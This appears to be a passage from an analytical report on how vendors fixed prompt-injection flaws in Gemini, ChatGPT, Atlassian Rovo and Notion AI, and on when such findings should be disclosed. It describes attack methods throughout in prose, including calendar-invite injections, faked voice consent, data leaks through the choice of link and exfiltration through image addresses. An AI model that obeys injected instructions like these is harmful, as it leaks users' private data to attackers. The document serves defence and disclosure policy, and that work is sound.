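| 2 April 2026 | Gavish explains that changes to settings are faster than retraining | How long either takes |

The most informative entry, for 13 June, shows that Google was still rolling out its classifiers three weeks after the 90 days it had requested from the researchers ended on 23 May. Google's blog described confirmations and link cleaning in the present tense, as features Gemini already had. This suggests that they arrived before the classifiers had reached everyone, which is consistent with the ideal order, but verb tense in a company blog is weak evidence.

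Model hardening does not fit the ideal order at all. In the same post, Google credited adversarial training with making Gemini 2.5 more resistant, while Nassi and colleagues name 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro as examples of the models behind the assistant they studied. So a hardened model was available before the classifiers had finished rolling out. The training had probably begun before the report arrived. Google describes its response as speeding up work already in progress, and half-finished work may well be completed before a quicker measure that starts from nothing.

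If a finder retries the attack later and it fails, the reason could be a new rule, a better classifier, a confirmation step or a different model. Only the vendor can find out which, by switching the defences off one at a time.

### Gradual release and rollback

Online services commonly release a change to a small share of users, watch for problems, and then increase the share. If something goes wrong, engineers roll back to the previous version. Google's phrase "in the process of rolling out" is compatible with this method, but the company does not publish the size of each step or the conditions for moving to the next.

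Releasing in stages makes sense for a new classifier. Suppose that ten million people each make five requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocks one request in 1,000. If it were released to everybody, it would wrongly block 50,000 requests on the first day. If it were released to 1% of users, it would wrongly block 500, which is probably enough for engineers to notice a pattern, such as a failure on invitations in one language.

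During that trial, however, the other 99% of users lack the new defence. The vendor has to weigh the known flaw against a possible fault in the new defence, and the right pace depends on what the flaw can do. A day of wrongly blocked requests seems acceptable to stop attackers getting live video from someone's phone, but probably not to stop unwanted advertising.

Rolling back a security measure can also reopen the vulnerability. The safest course is to keep the temporary rule in force until the new classifier has reached all users and worked properly for a while. If the classifier has to be withdrawn during that time, users lose a feature for a few more days but remain protected. If the vendor had removed the rule on the day the classifier was released, withdrawing the classifier would leave users unprotected.

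A partial release can also mislead the finder, whose test account may or may not have the new defence. An attack may fail on that account but still work on others, or it may succeed only because the release has not reached the account yet. A vendor that wants useful confirmation from the finder should say when the defence will reach all users, or make sure the finder's account has it.

### Fixes on the server and fixes on the phone

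Most of the defences above run on Google's servers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the November 2025 classifier improvements were a server-side fix. The vendor decides when to release such a fix and, once the rollout ends, can be fairly sure that nobody is still using the old version.

A fix for software on users' devices has to reach each device. Unit 42 found that a malicious browser extension could take over the Gemini panel in Chrome and reach the camera, the microphone and local files. Google released a fix in early January 2026, before Unit 42 published its findings, but users could only begin to receive it then.

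The Gemini lock-screen flaw of 2026 shows how unclear this can become on a phone. Gemini can answer some requests while an Android phone is locked. Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* explains that the user must first unlock the phone for requests involving personal content, such as reading the calendar. A separate setting lets Gemini make calls and send text messages without unlocking, so sending a text from a locked phone is not in itself a flaw.

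*Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone* (Cluley, 2026) describes a flaw on phones running Android 16. When the owner had withdrawn Gemini's access to messaging, the phone asked for a PIN, but a particular touch gesture skipped the request. Someone holding the phone could then send texts and WhatsApp messages in the owner's name. They could also reconnect Gemini to apps the owner had disconnected, and the connection remained after the owner unlocked the phone.

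None of the seven defences helps much against this attack. There is no hidden text to detect, the model is doing what its user asks, and any confirmation request would go to the thief. The failure is in the ordinary software that should have checked who was holding the phone.

Google has not published the exact cause. ETV Bharat's *Android Bug Allowed Gemini To Let Anyone Send Messages* (2026) reports that researchers suspect the step in which the phone passes from the lock screen to an app. It also mentions Deep Research, a Gemini feature that investigates a topic at length. Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* (2026) treats the Deep Research problem as a separate bypass, and Cluley also distinguishes the July flaw from earlier ones. This seems right, because the gesture does not depend on Deep Research. In *Android Lock Screen Bypass Through Google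 Gemini*, the person at the security company Payatu who found one of the earlier bypasses attributes it to a race condition, an error that appears only when two events happen in an unlucky order. The July flaw could well be a race condition too, since it depends on pressing two things at once, but nobody has confirmed this.

The fix has probably been fully rolled out, but Google does not appear to have confirmed this. In mid-July a Google spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site that had received reports since May, that the company had implemented a fix. ETV Bharat quotes the spokesperson as saying that it was "scheduled for a full deployment this week". The spokesperson added that the bug was not specific to Google's own Pixel phones, but did not list the affected models. According to Privacy Guides, Google claimed to have patched the Deep Research bypass in 2024, but the researcher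 who found it says that the patch was too narrow and that the bypass still worked in 2026.

How the July fix reached phones is also uncertain. It apparently did not come through the monthly Android security updates, at least at first, because GoogleWatchBlog's *Android* (2026) reports that the July and August editions contained no fixes and that the next large batch was due in September. TuttoAndroid's *Le novità dell'aggiornamento di sistema di Google di agosto 2026 (aggiornato)* (2026) describes other ways Google updates a phone's software, through the Play Store, individual system apps and Google Play system updates. An update to one of those apps would fit a rollout lasting about a week, as would a change to a setting that Google controls remotely. If Google changed a remote setting, the fix for a flaw on the phone would have come from a server.

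The date of a phone's last Android security update therefore does not reliably show whether it has the fix. Installing pending app updates is sensible, as is Cluley's interim recommendation to turn off "Use Gemini without unlocking", or at least the permission for calls and messages. Disabling a feature is the first stage of a staged response, but here Google left it to each user. Owners whose phones have been out of their hands also have reason to check which apps are connected to Gemini, since the fix would not necessarily undo a connection that someone had already made through the vulnerability.

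## When a flaw counts as fixed

In its statement on the Gemini findings, which Nassi and colleagues print in full, Google writes that it "investigated and fixed these issues". Near the end, it claims only that its measures have "substantially hardened" the assistants against such attacks. The two claims differ because an attack can fail in the form the finder reported but still succeed in another.

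A flaw can count as fixed under at least three standards. Under the replay standard, it is fixed when the reported example no longer works. Under the rate standard, it is fixed when variations of the example succeed less often than a stated rate. Under the design standard, it is fixed when the harmful result is impossible, whatever the model does.

### What each standard demands

To meet the replay standard, an analyst needs the finder's exact text, the same question to the assistant, the same interface and settings, and enough repetitions that a run of failures is unlikely to be luck. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a reported attack on ChatGPT that worked 50% of the time in testing. If nothing had changed, ten attempts in a row would all fail about 0.1% of the time. If an attack worked only 5% of the time, the analyst would need 59 straight failures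 to bring the chance of such a run without a fix below 5%.

A replay fix blocks one pattern of text, so it rarely affects legitimate requests, but it gives users little protection against a reworded attack.

The rate standard requires a stated rate, the test conditions behind it, and attack variations that the testers adapted to the defences. To show at 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, a vendor needs 299 attempts that all fail, or 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%, assuming the attempts are independent. The result covers only the kinds of attack in the test, so the vendor has to repeat the tests when a new technique appears.

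Usefulness tends to suffer as the target rate falls, because stricter detectors and extra confirmations also get in the way of honest requests.

To meet the design standard, the vendor has to list every route to the harmful result and show that ordinary software closes each one, even if the attacker completely controls what the model writes. No number of failed attacks can establish this, because the next attempt might work. OpenAI analyses such routes in terms of sources and sinks. A source is anything that lets an attacker influence the system, such as an email, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. An attack needs both, so removing either one blocks it.

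OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so its software limits how much the worker can refund. The limit holds however convincing a customer is, but it also applies when a customer really is owed more. Similarly, an assistant that cannot open web addresses after reading mail cannot follow an airline's check-in link for a user who wants it to.

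The design standard also requires a precise description of the result. Engineers can check in the code that "Gemini cannot start a video call unless the user taps a button," but they cannot check a claim as broad as "Nobody can trick Gemini" that way.

### The arithmetic of "unlikely"

Nassi and colleagues' estimate of the remaining risk is the closest thing to a published standard for the Gemini case. With defences in place, their scores for the six likelihood factors, from equipment to user interaction, have a mean of

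(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7/6 ≈ 1.17

The mean is 7/6, or about 1.17, which is just inside the "unlikely" band. One more point would bring it to 8/6, or about 1.33, and raise the risk of 13 of the 14 threats.

| Impact | Number of threats | Risk at 1.17 | Risk at 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or severe | 6 | Medium | High |
| Moderate | 4 | Low | Medium |
| Minor | 3 | Very low | Low |
| Negligible | 1 | Very low | Very low |

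Phishing may not belong among the six classes of threat that would become high risk. Nassi and colleagues originally scored it 0 for user interaction, but their later table gives every class a 2. With the original 0, phishing has a mean of 0.83 and would stay at medium risk after an extra point.

To be rated "very unlikely", an attack would need a total of 3 or less, and opportunity and user interaction already contribute 5. Making the attack harder to build therefore cannot bring a threat with critical impact below medium risk. Only a lower impact score could do that. A defence that met the design standard would lower that score by preventing the video call or the leak, but Nassi and colleagues leave the impact scores unchanged.

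The estimate is therefore closest to the rate standard, though it contains no measured rate. The researchers also give all five classes the same scores, although their table lists five defences against attacks that open other apps and only one, a limit on chains of tools, against tool misuse. It is hard to see why getting past one confirmation request would take a cluster of AI processors and months of work.

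The defences assumed in the paper also differ from those in Google's statement, and only confirmations clearly appear in both. The paper's abstract attributes the lower risk to "deployed mitigations", which a reader could easily take to mean the ones Google deployed.

### A listener who cannot see the question

Yair's later work for SafeBreach, published in June 2026, is a better test of Google's 2025 fix because he was one of the people who found the original flaw, and he attacked the product with the fix in place. The fix met the replay standard, since his old technique of delaying an action no longer worked.

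Yair then tested which inputs Gemini would still accept. It opened a window if the user requested that or said yes to a confirmation question from Gemini. He inferred that a security check compared the user's last words with Gemini's last output and allowed the action if the user's words made sense as consent. This is an outsider's inference, not Google's description of its system.

His new attack arrived in a message notification and made the conversation the user heard differ from the one the check examined. Gemini's output included a request for permission that the listener either did not hear or could not understand, and a harmless question that they did hear. When the listener said yes to the harmless question, Gemini treated the answer as consent to the action. Someone reading the screen might have noticed the extra text, but a driver having messages read aloud could not check it.

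The attack restored almost all the consequences that the 2025 fix was supposed to prevent, including control of windows and live video through Zoom. It could also make Gemini do new things, such as present an invented message as coming from one of the user's real contacts, even if the attacker didn't know any of their names. Gemini could also save a false fact in stored memory or schedule a task that read the user's recent messages every day. Yair suspected that Google guarded stored memory more strictly than other functions, but that protection also failed once he could fake the user's consent.

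The video demonstration relied on a trusted web address that forwarded the phone to Zoom. Yair had set up the test phone so that SafeBreach's own domain led to a server he controlled. Gemini followed the redirect without asking the user, but a real attacker would also have needed a website with a clean record. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) cites redirects as a reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites.

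Google had not published a target rate, so nobody can say that its fix missed one. Yair writes that the video attack worked "flawlessly" but does not say how many times he tried it. If he is even roughly right, the success rate could not have been low for a set of variations that included his.

The fix failed the design standard because the request for consent passed through the same model that the attacker was steering. Ordinary software would have to ask for consent instead, in fixed wording that names the action and is read aloud to anyone using voice. This would slow every legitimate request to open a window, but the delay is probably justified because an open window exposes someone's home.

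The attack also allows a rough check on the residual-risk estimate. It needed a phone or laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2) and a way to message the victim, such as an email address (2). It could happen at any time (3) and relied on a common request (2). Even if preparation scores 0, the mean is 2.0, or "likely", two bands above the researchers' estimate. The comparison is inexact because Google's defences differed from those assumed in the estimate, but one security researcher got past them without inside knowledge.

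Google's next remedy, an improved classifier in November 2025, stopped the scenarios Yair had reported. That again meets the replay standard, with no published rate for variations. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the technique against real users.

### Ordinary requests from the wrong person

Miggo Security's attack, published in January 2026, again used a calendar invitation and leaked details of private meetings through a new event. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Miggo attributes the attack's success to its harmless wording. Any user might ask for a summary of their meetings or a new calendar entry. The request was harmful only because an outsider had made it and could read the result.

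This is a difficult case for a detector that looks for hostile text. Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) reports that Google uses a separate model to spot malicious prompts, and that Miggo's instructions passed because they appeared harmless. It also relays Miggo's claim that the attack got around defences added after SafeBreach's August 2025 report. In context, that report is the public calendar study, not the notification attacks, which SafeBreach disclosed privately to Google in the same month. Miggo's claim therefore doesn't establish whether the November classifier was already running when Miggo tested the attack.

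Nothing in Miggo's work suggests that the original calendar attacks had started working again, so Google's fixes still met the replay standard. Either the "numerous variations" that Google tested did not include requests this ordinary, or the defences failed to catch them in practice.

The earlier fix failed the design standard because details of private meetings could still leave the account. Google had concentrated on web links, but Miggo got the data out through the calendar itself. In its statement, Google had promised to require explicit approval for potentially risky operations on Workspace data, yet The Hacker News quotes Miggo as saying that the attacker could read the data without the user "ever taking any action". Apparently Gemini either did not classify creating an event as risky or did not enforce the approval requirement.

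Google could rule out this route by preventing Gemini, once it has read an outsider's text, from writing to any event that other people can see. This would inconvenience people who use Gemini to put an agenda in a shared calendar, since nearly every calendar contains invitations from someone else. They would have to create the event themselves or approve it on a screen that showed both its contents and who could see it.

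Blocking one leak route at a time also caused trouble in Gemini apart from the Miggo case, though the published record does not show which came first. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack that sent out a user's saved information and location through Gemini's web browsing tool. Gemini had defences against leaks through images, but they did not apply to that tool. A claim that image leaks were fixed could have been correct while the same data still leaked through the browsing tool.

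### A rule that held and still failed

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a fix to ChatGPT and an attack that got around it. Earlier attacks had made ChatGPT add private data to a web address, so that opening the address sent the data to the attacker. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open addresses only exactly as it had received them.

Radware's new attack worked without breaking that rule. The attacker supplied a set of complete addresses, and ChatGPT conveyed the private data through which ones it opened, so it never had to change an address. The user only had to ask for help with their email. The data then left through OpenAI's servers, not through anything visible on the user's device.

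Radware's account confirms that the attack bypassed an earlier fix but does not name the flaw that prompted that fix. Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), a repost of a news report, identifies the flaw as ShadowLeak and adds that OpenAI's restriction blocked it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* also links the restriction to an earlier attack on Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long investigations. ShadowLeak, which Radware (2025) announced in September, was an attack on that tool.

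CIO Influence reports that OpenAI told Radware about the ShadowLeak fix on 3 September 2025. Radware submitted ZombieAgent 23 days later, on 26 September. It then sent an improved version, claiming a 100% success rate. Bugcrowd, the platform that received the report, reproduced the attack the next day.

OpenAI's earlier fix had therefore met the replay standard. It could not have kept attacks to a low success rate across any set of variations that included Radware's improved attack. It came close to the design standard, but only for preventing ChatGPT from writing data into an address, and users needed protection against the data reaching an attacker by any means.

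A restriction on stored memory had a similar gap. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had already used connectors to services such as email, but Radware found that it could still use memory first and connectors second. This allowed an attack to persist into new conversations. A restriction on using two features together needs to be tested in both orders, which is easier to overlook in a product with dozens of tools.

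Radware says OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware did not explain how the fix worked. *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, attributes the fix to a new rule that ChatGPT may open links from emails only if they appear in a public index. OpenAI described a similar rule in January 2026 without mentioning ZombieAgent, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed.

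Under the January rule, a crawler with no access to users' conversations builds an index of addresses that are already public. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it isn't, ChatGPT must look for another site or show the user a warning. OpenAI reasons that an address that existed independently of the conversation is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data. The principle is sensible, but some risk remains.

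This rule causes extra interruptions for users. Some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their pages, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* explains that ChatGPT requires users to confirm every link to those sites. OpenAI acknowledges that frequent warnings can teach people to click through without thinking.

### Managing attacks or ruling out results

Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI similarly calls leaks through web addresses an ongoing engineering problem and "not a one-time fix". The record supports them, since Google and OpenAI both stopped the attacks in the original reports and researchers then found others. Attackers adapt, and every new tool gives them another possible sink.

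If prompt injection needs permanent management, a vendor's announcement that it has "fixed" an injection should normally mean that known attacks succeed less often. Customers then need to know how often those attacks still succeed, because without published rates an outsider cannot distinguish a well-managed problem from one that keeps coming back.

OpenAI concedes that filters on incoming text do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising them can be as hard as recognising a lie. It therefore wants to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, which is close to the critics' position.

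SafeBreach argues that the present architecture is flawed because a single model receives the system's instructions and the user's together, and it urges vendors to move beyond local repairs. Some of Nassi and colleagues' proposals are broader. One would prevent the assistant from updating stored memory after a tool had brought in outside data. If that rule had applied for the whole conversation, it would have stopped a notification from planting a false fact, however convincing the user's consent appeared.

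The critics also have to accept limits. Blocking every channel that could leak data would not stop Gemini from reading out a false message in a friend's name, because reading messages is the service the user asked for. Nassi and colleagues argue that defences should make functions safe to use, rather than simply disable them, and they still rate attacks on their defended assistant as "unlikely", not impossible.

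OpenAI's Lockdown Mode shows how much a vendor may have to remove to approach the design standard. It is available on all plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The company disables some features entirely where it cannot give a strong guarantee. Users lose Deep Research, agent mode, file downloads for analysis and some images, and their search results may be out of date.

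Even so, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". Data may still leak through connected apps or unanticipated combinations of features. Hidden instructions in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer, and users with personal accounts can turn the protection off for a single chat.

The remaining risk depends partly on an organisation's settings. In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app, so administrators decide which actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to let an app write data only when they are confident no malicious person can see the result. A calendar that lets an assistant create events visible to outside guests would not meet that condition. Miggo's attack on Gemini used such an event.

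A vendor doesn't have to apply the same standard to every consequence. A low measured rate of unwanted advertising may be enough, since the harm is small and a strict rule would block many useful answers. For live video from someone's phone, the vendor can reasonably require a tap on a button that the model cannot press. This would prevent hidden text from starting a call, though drivers could no longer join one by voice.

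## When a finding should be published

An embargo normally ends when a fix reaches users or when an agreed deadline passes. Neither rule is easy to apply to an assistant, because a vendor can stop the reported attack while similar ones still work. The finder has to judge whether a partial fix is enough to justify publishing, and how long to wait if no fix arrives.

### What an embargo assumes

The case for an embargo depends on three premises: the vendor can reduce the risk in the time given, attackers do not already know about the flaw, and early publication would help attackers more than users. If all three are true, waiting protects people, and the finder loses little beyond the delay.

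Vendors of assistants have often reduced the risk within a few months. Radware reported ShadowLeak, its first attack on ChatGPT's research tool, on 18 June 2025 and heard about a fix 77 days later. OpenAI took 81 days to fix ZombieAgent, and Google took at most 89 to stop the notification attacks on Android. These fixes did not make the assistants immune, and ZombieAgent got around the defence that followed ShadowLeak. But a partial fix can be worth delaying publication for if it forces attackers to find a new attack.

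The benefit of waiting is probably uneven over those months, because vendors usually deploy the quickest defences first and much of the protection may arrive early. If a vendor asks for another month, the finder has good reason to ask what it will deploy in that time.

The premise about attackers' knowledge is weaker. Prompt injection has been public since 2022, and some details of the Gemini case were already public too. Nassi and colleagues got past Gemini's limits by having it delay an action until the user's next message, a technique SafeBreach credits to an earlier publication by Johann Rehberger. The embargo could protect only what was new, such as that a calendar invitation's title could carry the instruction and that the attack could reach the user's windows and camera. Those details were worth protecting, but a capable attacker who had read Rehberger's work could have tried a calendar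 invitation too.

A finder cannot easily tell whether someone else has already found the same flaw. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in products from Google and other companies, explains in its disclosure policy that it usually cannot know whether an attacker found a flaw first. It has seen attackers do so often enough that it considers this possibility when setting deadlines.

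Whether early publication helps attackers more than users depends on what the finder publishes. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little, because each flaw is typically one part of a longer attack and the other parts take a lot of work. But it also says that attackers who reuse published bugs prefer those that need little further work, such as design flaws and logic errors. Many prompt injections also need little further work. Someone who copies a working injection into an invitation may need no other flaw and hardly any skill, so Project Zero's argument does not cover publishing the text of an attack on an unprotected assistant.

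Before a server-side fix, users have nothing to install, but they may be able to protect themselves by changing a setting. Gemini users, for example, could have restricted who can add events to their calendar or disconnected the feature that reads notifications. They would have needed to know which feature was dangerous, but not the wording of the attack. After the fix, users don't have to do anything, so the usual reason to delay publication further, giving people time to update, doesn't apply.

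A simple model shows what matters most. Suppose successful attacks occur at a steady rate until the vendor fixes the flaw. Early publication then does less harm than an embargo if

(attacks per day after publication) × (days to a public fix) < (attacks per day in secret) × (days to a private fix).

If publicity cuts the repair time from 80 days to two, publishing does less harm than waiting unless attacks become more than 40 times as frequent. If it cuts the repair time only to 60 days, publishing does more harm if attacks increase by more than a third. The model leaves out attacks on other products with the same weakness, and outsiders can seldom estimate how frequent attacks would be in either case. But it explains why a finder might reasonably wait if the vendor is working on a fix and publish if it isn't.

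### Bargury's argument against secrecy

In April 2025, security researcher Michael Bargury rejected embargoes for most prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that a vendor that blocks one prompt and calls the problem "fixed" gives its customers false confidence.

Bargury thinks organisations need vivid examples, which successful injections supply, to decide well how much risk to accept from an agent. He also doubts that vendors will hold back powerful features for safety without public scrutiny. An embargo withholds the examples from customers and delays that scrutiny.

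His exception for mistakes in an agent's architecture covers risky choices that a vendor has made without realising it.

His argument is easiest to answer where he compares prompt injections with malware. As he says, defenders quickly share new malware, "or rather its hash", a short fingerprint computed from the file that lets others recognise it but not run it. A prompt injection has no good equivalent, because a fingerprint of the exact text would miss the same request in other words, and sharing the text itself would give readers a working attack. The malware that defenders share has also usually come from an attacker, while a researcher's injection may be known to nobody else, so publishing it could lead to the first real attacks.

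Even if nobody can fix prompt injection in the model, an embargo can give the vendor time to change the rest of the assistant, as Google did when it required more confirmations and checked links.

Bargury's exception may also cover more than he intended. Notion AI saved edits before the user had approved them. Atlassian's assistant Rovo opened web addresses it had composed itself, and Gemini relied on the model to ask the user for consent even when an attacker was steering that model. Each is an architectural mistake that someone demonstrated with a prompt. If finders reported all such mistakes privately, Bargury's rule would differ from ordinary practice mainly for injections that only show again that a model will follow hidden text.

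The reply does not refute his point about informed choice. Customers need to know what can go wrong, and it does not help them if only the vendor knows. But a finder can tell them which product and which data are at risk without publishing a working attack.

### Deadlines for software that people install

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days from the report to fix a flaw. If a fix reaches users in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If the vendor commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline, the team may grant a grace period, but it still publishes by day 120. Otherwise, it publishes on day 90. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is seven days, with three days' grace.

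CERT/CC's own default is shorter. It publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch is available.

Project Zero adopted deadlines after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Between February 2015, when the team introduced the grace period, and July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws that were new or fixed. Vendors fixed 1,629 of these (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, and the team published the remaining 60 without a fix. It also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period. Project Zero is judging its own policy, and vendors may have improved for other reasons, but the great majority evidently could meet a deadline.

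The rule's details reflect how installed software reaches people. Project Zero introduced the grace period after cases such as a vendor whose monthly update was due two days after the deadline. The 30 days after a fix give users time to install it. Users cannot safely take much longer, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch fixed.

Users may also have to wait for an update to install. A chip maker may have a fix that the phone makers using its chips have not yet put into their own updates, a delay that Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the "upstream patch gap". Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 to shorten it. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details.

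Most of these arrangements serve little purpose when an assistant's vendor fixes a vulnerability on its own servers. Users don't have to wait for a monthly update, and attackers get no new version to reverse-engineer, though they can still probe the assistant to see what it now refuses. Users also have nothing to install, so there is no reason to delay publication by 30 days for installation. A delay might still help if the vendor used it to test variations of the attack, but then the finder should agree to it for that reason.

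The 90-day deadline is easier to defend because it limits how long a vendor can delay, which is as useful for an assistant as for a phone. But it is hard to decide whether the vendor has met it. A software patch either exists or doesn't, while an assistant's vendor may have three of five planned defences running on day 90 and a classifier that has reached half its users. The finder should therefore agree with the vendor at the start on what will count as a fix, such as a confirmation step that reaches every account.

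The early notice in Project Zero's trial suits assistants. Willis concedes that it could bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no other companies downstream, since they alone can repair the flaw, and assistant vendors are largely in that position. But the notice would give attackers almost no help, because they already assume that assistants are open to injection, and it would let customers see how long a report had been waiting.

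OpenAI follows a different rule for flaws that its staff and AI tools find in other companies' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI does not commit to strict timelines and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor does not respond or has not acted diligently, or if the law or the safety of users requires it.

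This flexibility helps a vendor with a difficult repair, and the exceptions prevent the vendor from delaying forever. But a vendor cannot tell in advance when OpenAI will decide that it has been too slow. Project Zero's history suggests that a vendor is more likely to hurry if it knows the publication date.

### The Gemini dates

Nassi and colleagues sent Google a detailed report and videos through its bug bounty program on 22 February 2025. They also directly asked several Google employees to escalate the matter. Google asked for 90 days to "identify, develop, and deploy mitigations", and the researchers agreed. Counted from the date of the report, that period ended on 23 May.

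Google and the researchers met by video on 6 March, 12 days after the report, and the researchers answered further questions from Google's abuse and AI rewards teams. Google had asked for 90 days before publication but had not finished rolling out its classifiers when that period ended. On 26 June, it asked the researchers to include its statement in their paper. They published in August, at least ten weeks after the 90 days ended.

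The extra time was useful because some users would not yet have had the classifiers if the researchers had published everything on 23 May. Gemini's other users knew less about their exposure during the wait, but most of them could have done little with that knowledge beyond changing a calendar setting.

### Five timelines compared

The table compares the Gemini calendar attacks with four other findings. The last column shows when each would have become public under Project Zero's rule.

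| Finding | Reported | Fix | Published | Days from report to fix | Project Zero's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini calendar attacks | 22 February 2025 | By 26 June 2025 | August 2025 | Up to 124 | 23 May 2025 |
| Gemini notifications on Android | 17 August 2025 | By 14 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 | Up to 89 | By 14 December 2025 |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 81 | 15 January 2026 |
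| RovoBlast (Atlassian Rovo) | 4 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | July 2026 | 246 | 2 February 2026 |
| Notion AI | 24 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 7 January 2026 | 14 | 29 December 2025 |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. Google's two dates are when it confirmed its defences, which may already have been running for some time. If Google's early measures had counted as a fix before 23 May, Project Zero's rule would have set 22 June as the latest date for publishing the calendar attacks. For ZombieAgent, Radware (2026) announced the finding on 8 January, and eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* confirms the months of the report and the fix.

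The RovoBlast dates come from loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, a record on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd. The security company Varonis also claims the discovery. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) says the finding was published through Bugcrowd but gives no report date, and The Hacker News (2026) treats the Bugcrowd record as Varonis' own.

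ZombieAgent comes closest to Project Zero's rule, since Radware published 23 days after the fix, a week earlier than the rule sets. SafeBreach waited longest past the rule's date with the Android finding, publishing 201 days after Google confirmed that the attacks no longer worked. Users had nothing to install in those months, and the wait delayed a lesson that makers of other voice assistants could have used, that a listener may seem to approve a question they never heard.

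RovoBlast illustrates the risk of a long embargo. Atlassian's programme took 63 days to triage the report and another 183 days to fix the flaw. A 90-day deadline would have made the details public 156 days before the fix, when one click on a prepared link could expose a company's documents. Atlassian might have worked faster under such a deadline, but nobody can tell from the dates. A finder in that position could have published a warning without revealing the link's contents.

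Another company did roughly that with the same product, although it described the attack in more detail than a bare warning would. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how text hidden in an uploaded file could make Rovo send internal documents to an attacker. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for AI products, reported the attack on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It followed up on 4 June and 29 July but heard nothing more. It published on 5 August, 74 days after its report, while the attack still worked.

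In this case, publication gave customers information they could act on. Administrators who had turned off Rovo's web search learned that this did not stop the attack. The Hacker News points out that they could instead limit which apps and groups use Rovo. Someone using Gemini on a personal phone has fewer controls, so the argument for publishing before a fix is stronger for business products. The Hacker News could not confirm on 8 August that Atlassian had blocked the attack route.

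### Notion AI: published first, then fixed

Notion AI is an assistant that edits the shared documents companies keep in Notion. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a flaw in how the assistant asked for permission. Suppose a recruiter uploads a candidate's CV and asks Notion AI to update a table of applicants. Instructions hidden in the CV make the assistant add an image to the table, with an address that contains the table's text. Notion AI asks whether the user trusts the outside site, but only after it has saved the edit and the browser has requested the image. The attacker therefore receives the data whatever the user answers.

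In PromptArmor's demonstration, the leaked text included salary expectations, comments on candidates and goals for diversity in hiring.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, the bug bounty company. That day, it received an acknowledgement and a request to rewrite the report in another format, and it sent the new version. On 29 December, it learned that the report had been closed as "Not Applicable". It published its findings on 7 January 2026, 14 days after the first report.

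Notion contacted PromptArmor directly on the day of publication. The fix for document edits was live that night, and Notion confirmed it on 8 January. PromptArmor then added an update to its article saying that HackerOne's staff had apparently assessed the report before it reached Notion's own team, and that the team acted at once when it learned of the problem.

Notion fixed the flaw within a day of the public article, after two weeks of private reporting had achieved nothing. But according to the update, Notion's engineers had apparently never heard of the flaw before the article, so a private message to them might have worked just as fast. This makes the case a weaker argument for publication than the timing suggests. PromptArmor's timeline lists no attempt to reach Notion by another route in the nine days between the rejection and the article. Nassi and colleagues had guarded against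 this failure by writing to Google employees as well as to the bug bounty.

PromptArmor still had a fair reason to publish, because the programme Notion had chosen to receive reports had in effect told it that there was no vulnerability to keep confidential. By the same logic, if a vendor calls a report invalid or declines to fix the problem, Project Zero publishes the details and treats the matter as an ordinary bug. It says this encourages vendors to assess reports carefully. Notion's case suggests that finders could improve slightly on this practice by briefly notifying the vendor's security team of the planned date before publishing.

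Publication did carry a risk, because for part of a day anyone could read how the attack worked while Notion AI was still vulnerable to it. PromptArmor advised organisations to restrict the sources connected to the assistant and turn off web search, but these settings would not have stopped a recruiter from uploading a malicious CV. The article also described a similar leak in the assistant that drafts messages in Notion Mail, but the fix Notion confirmed covered only document edits.

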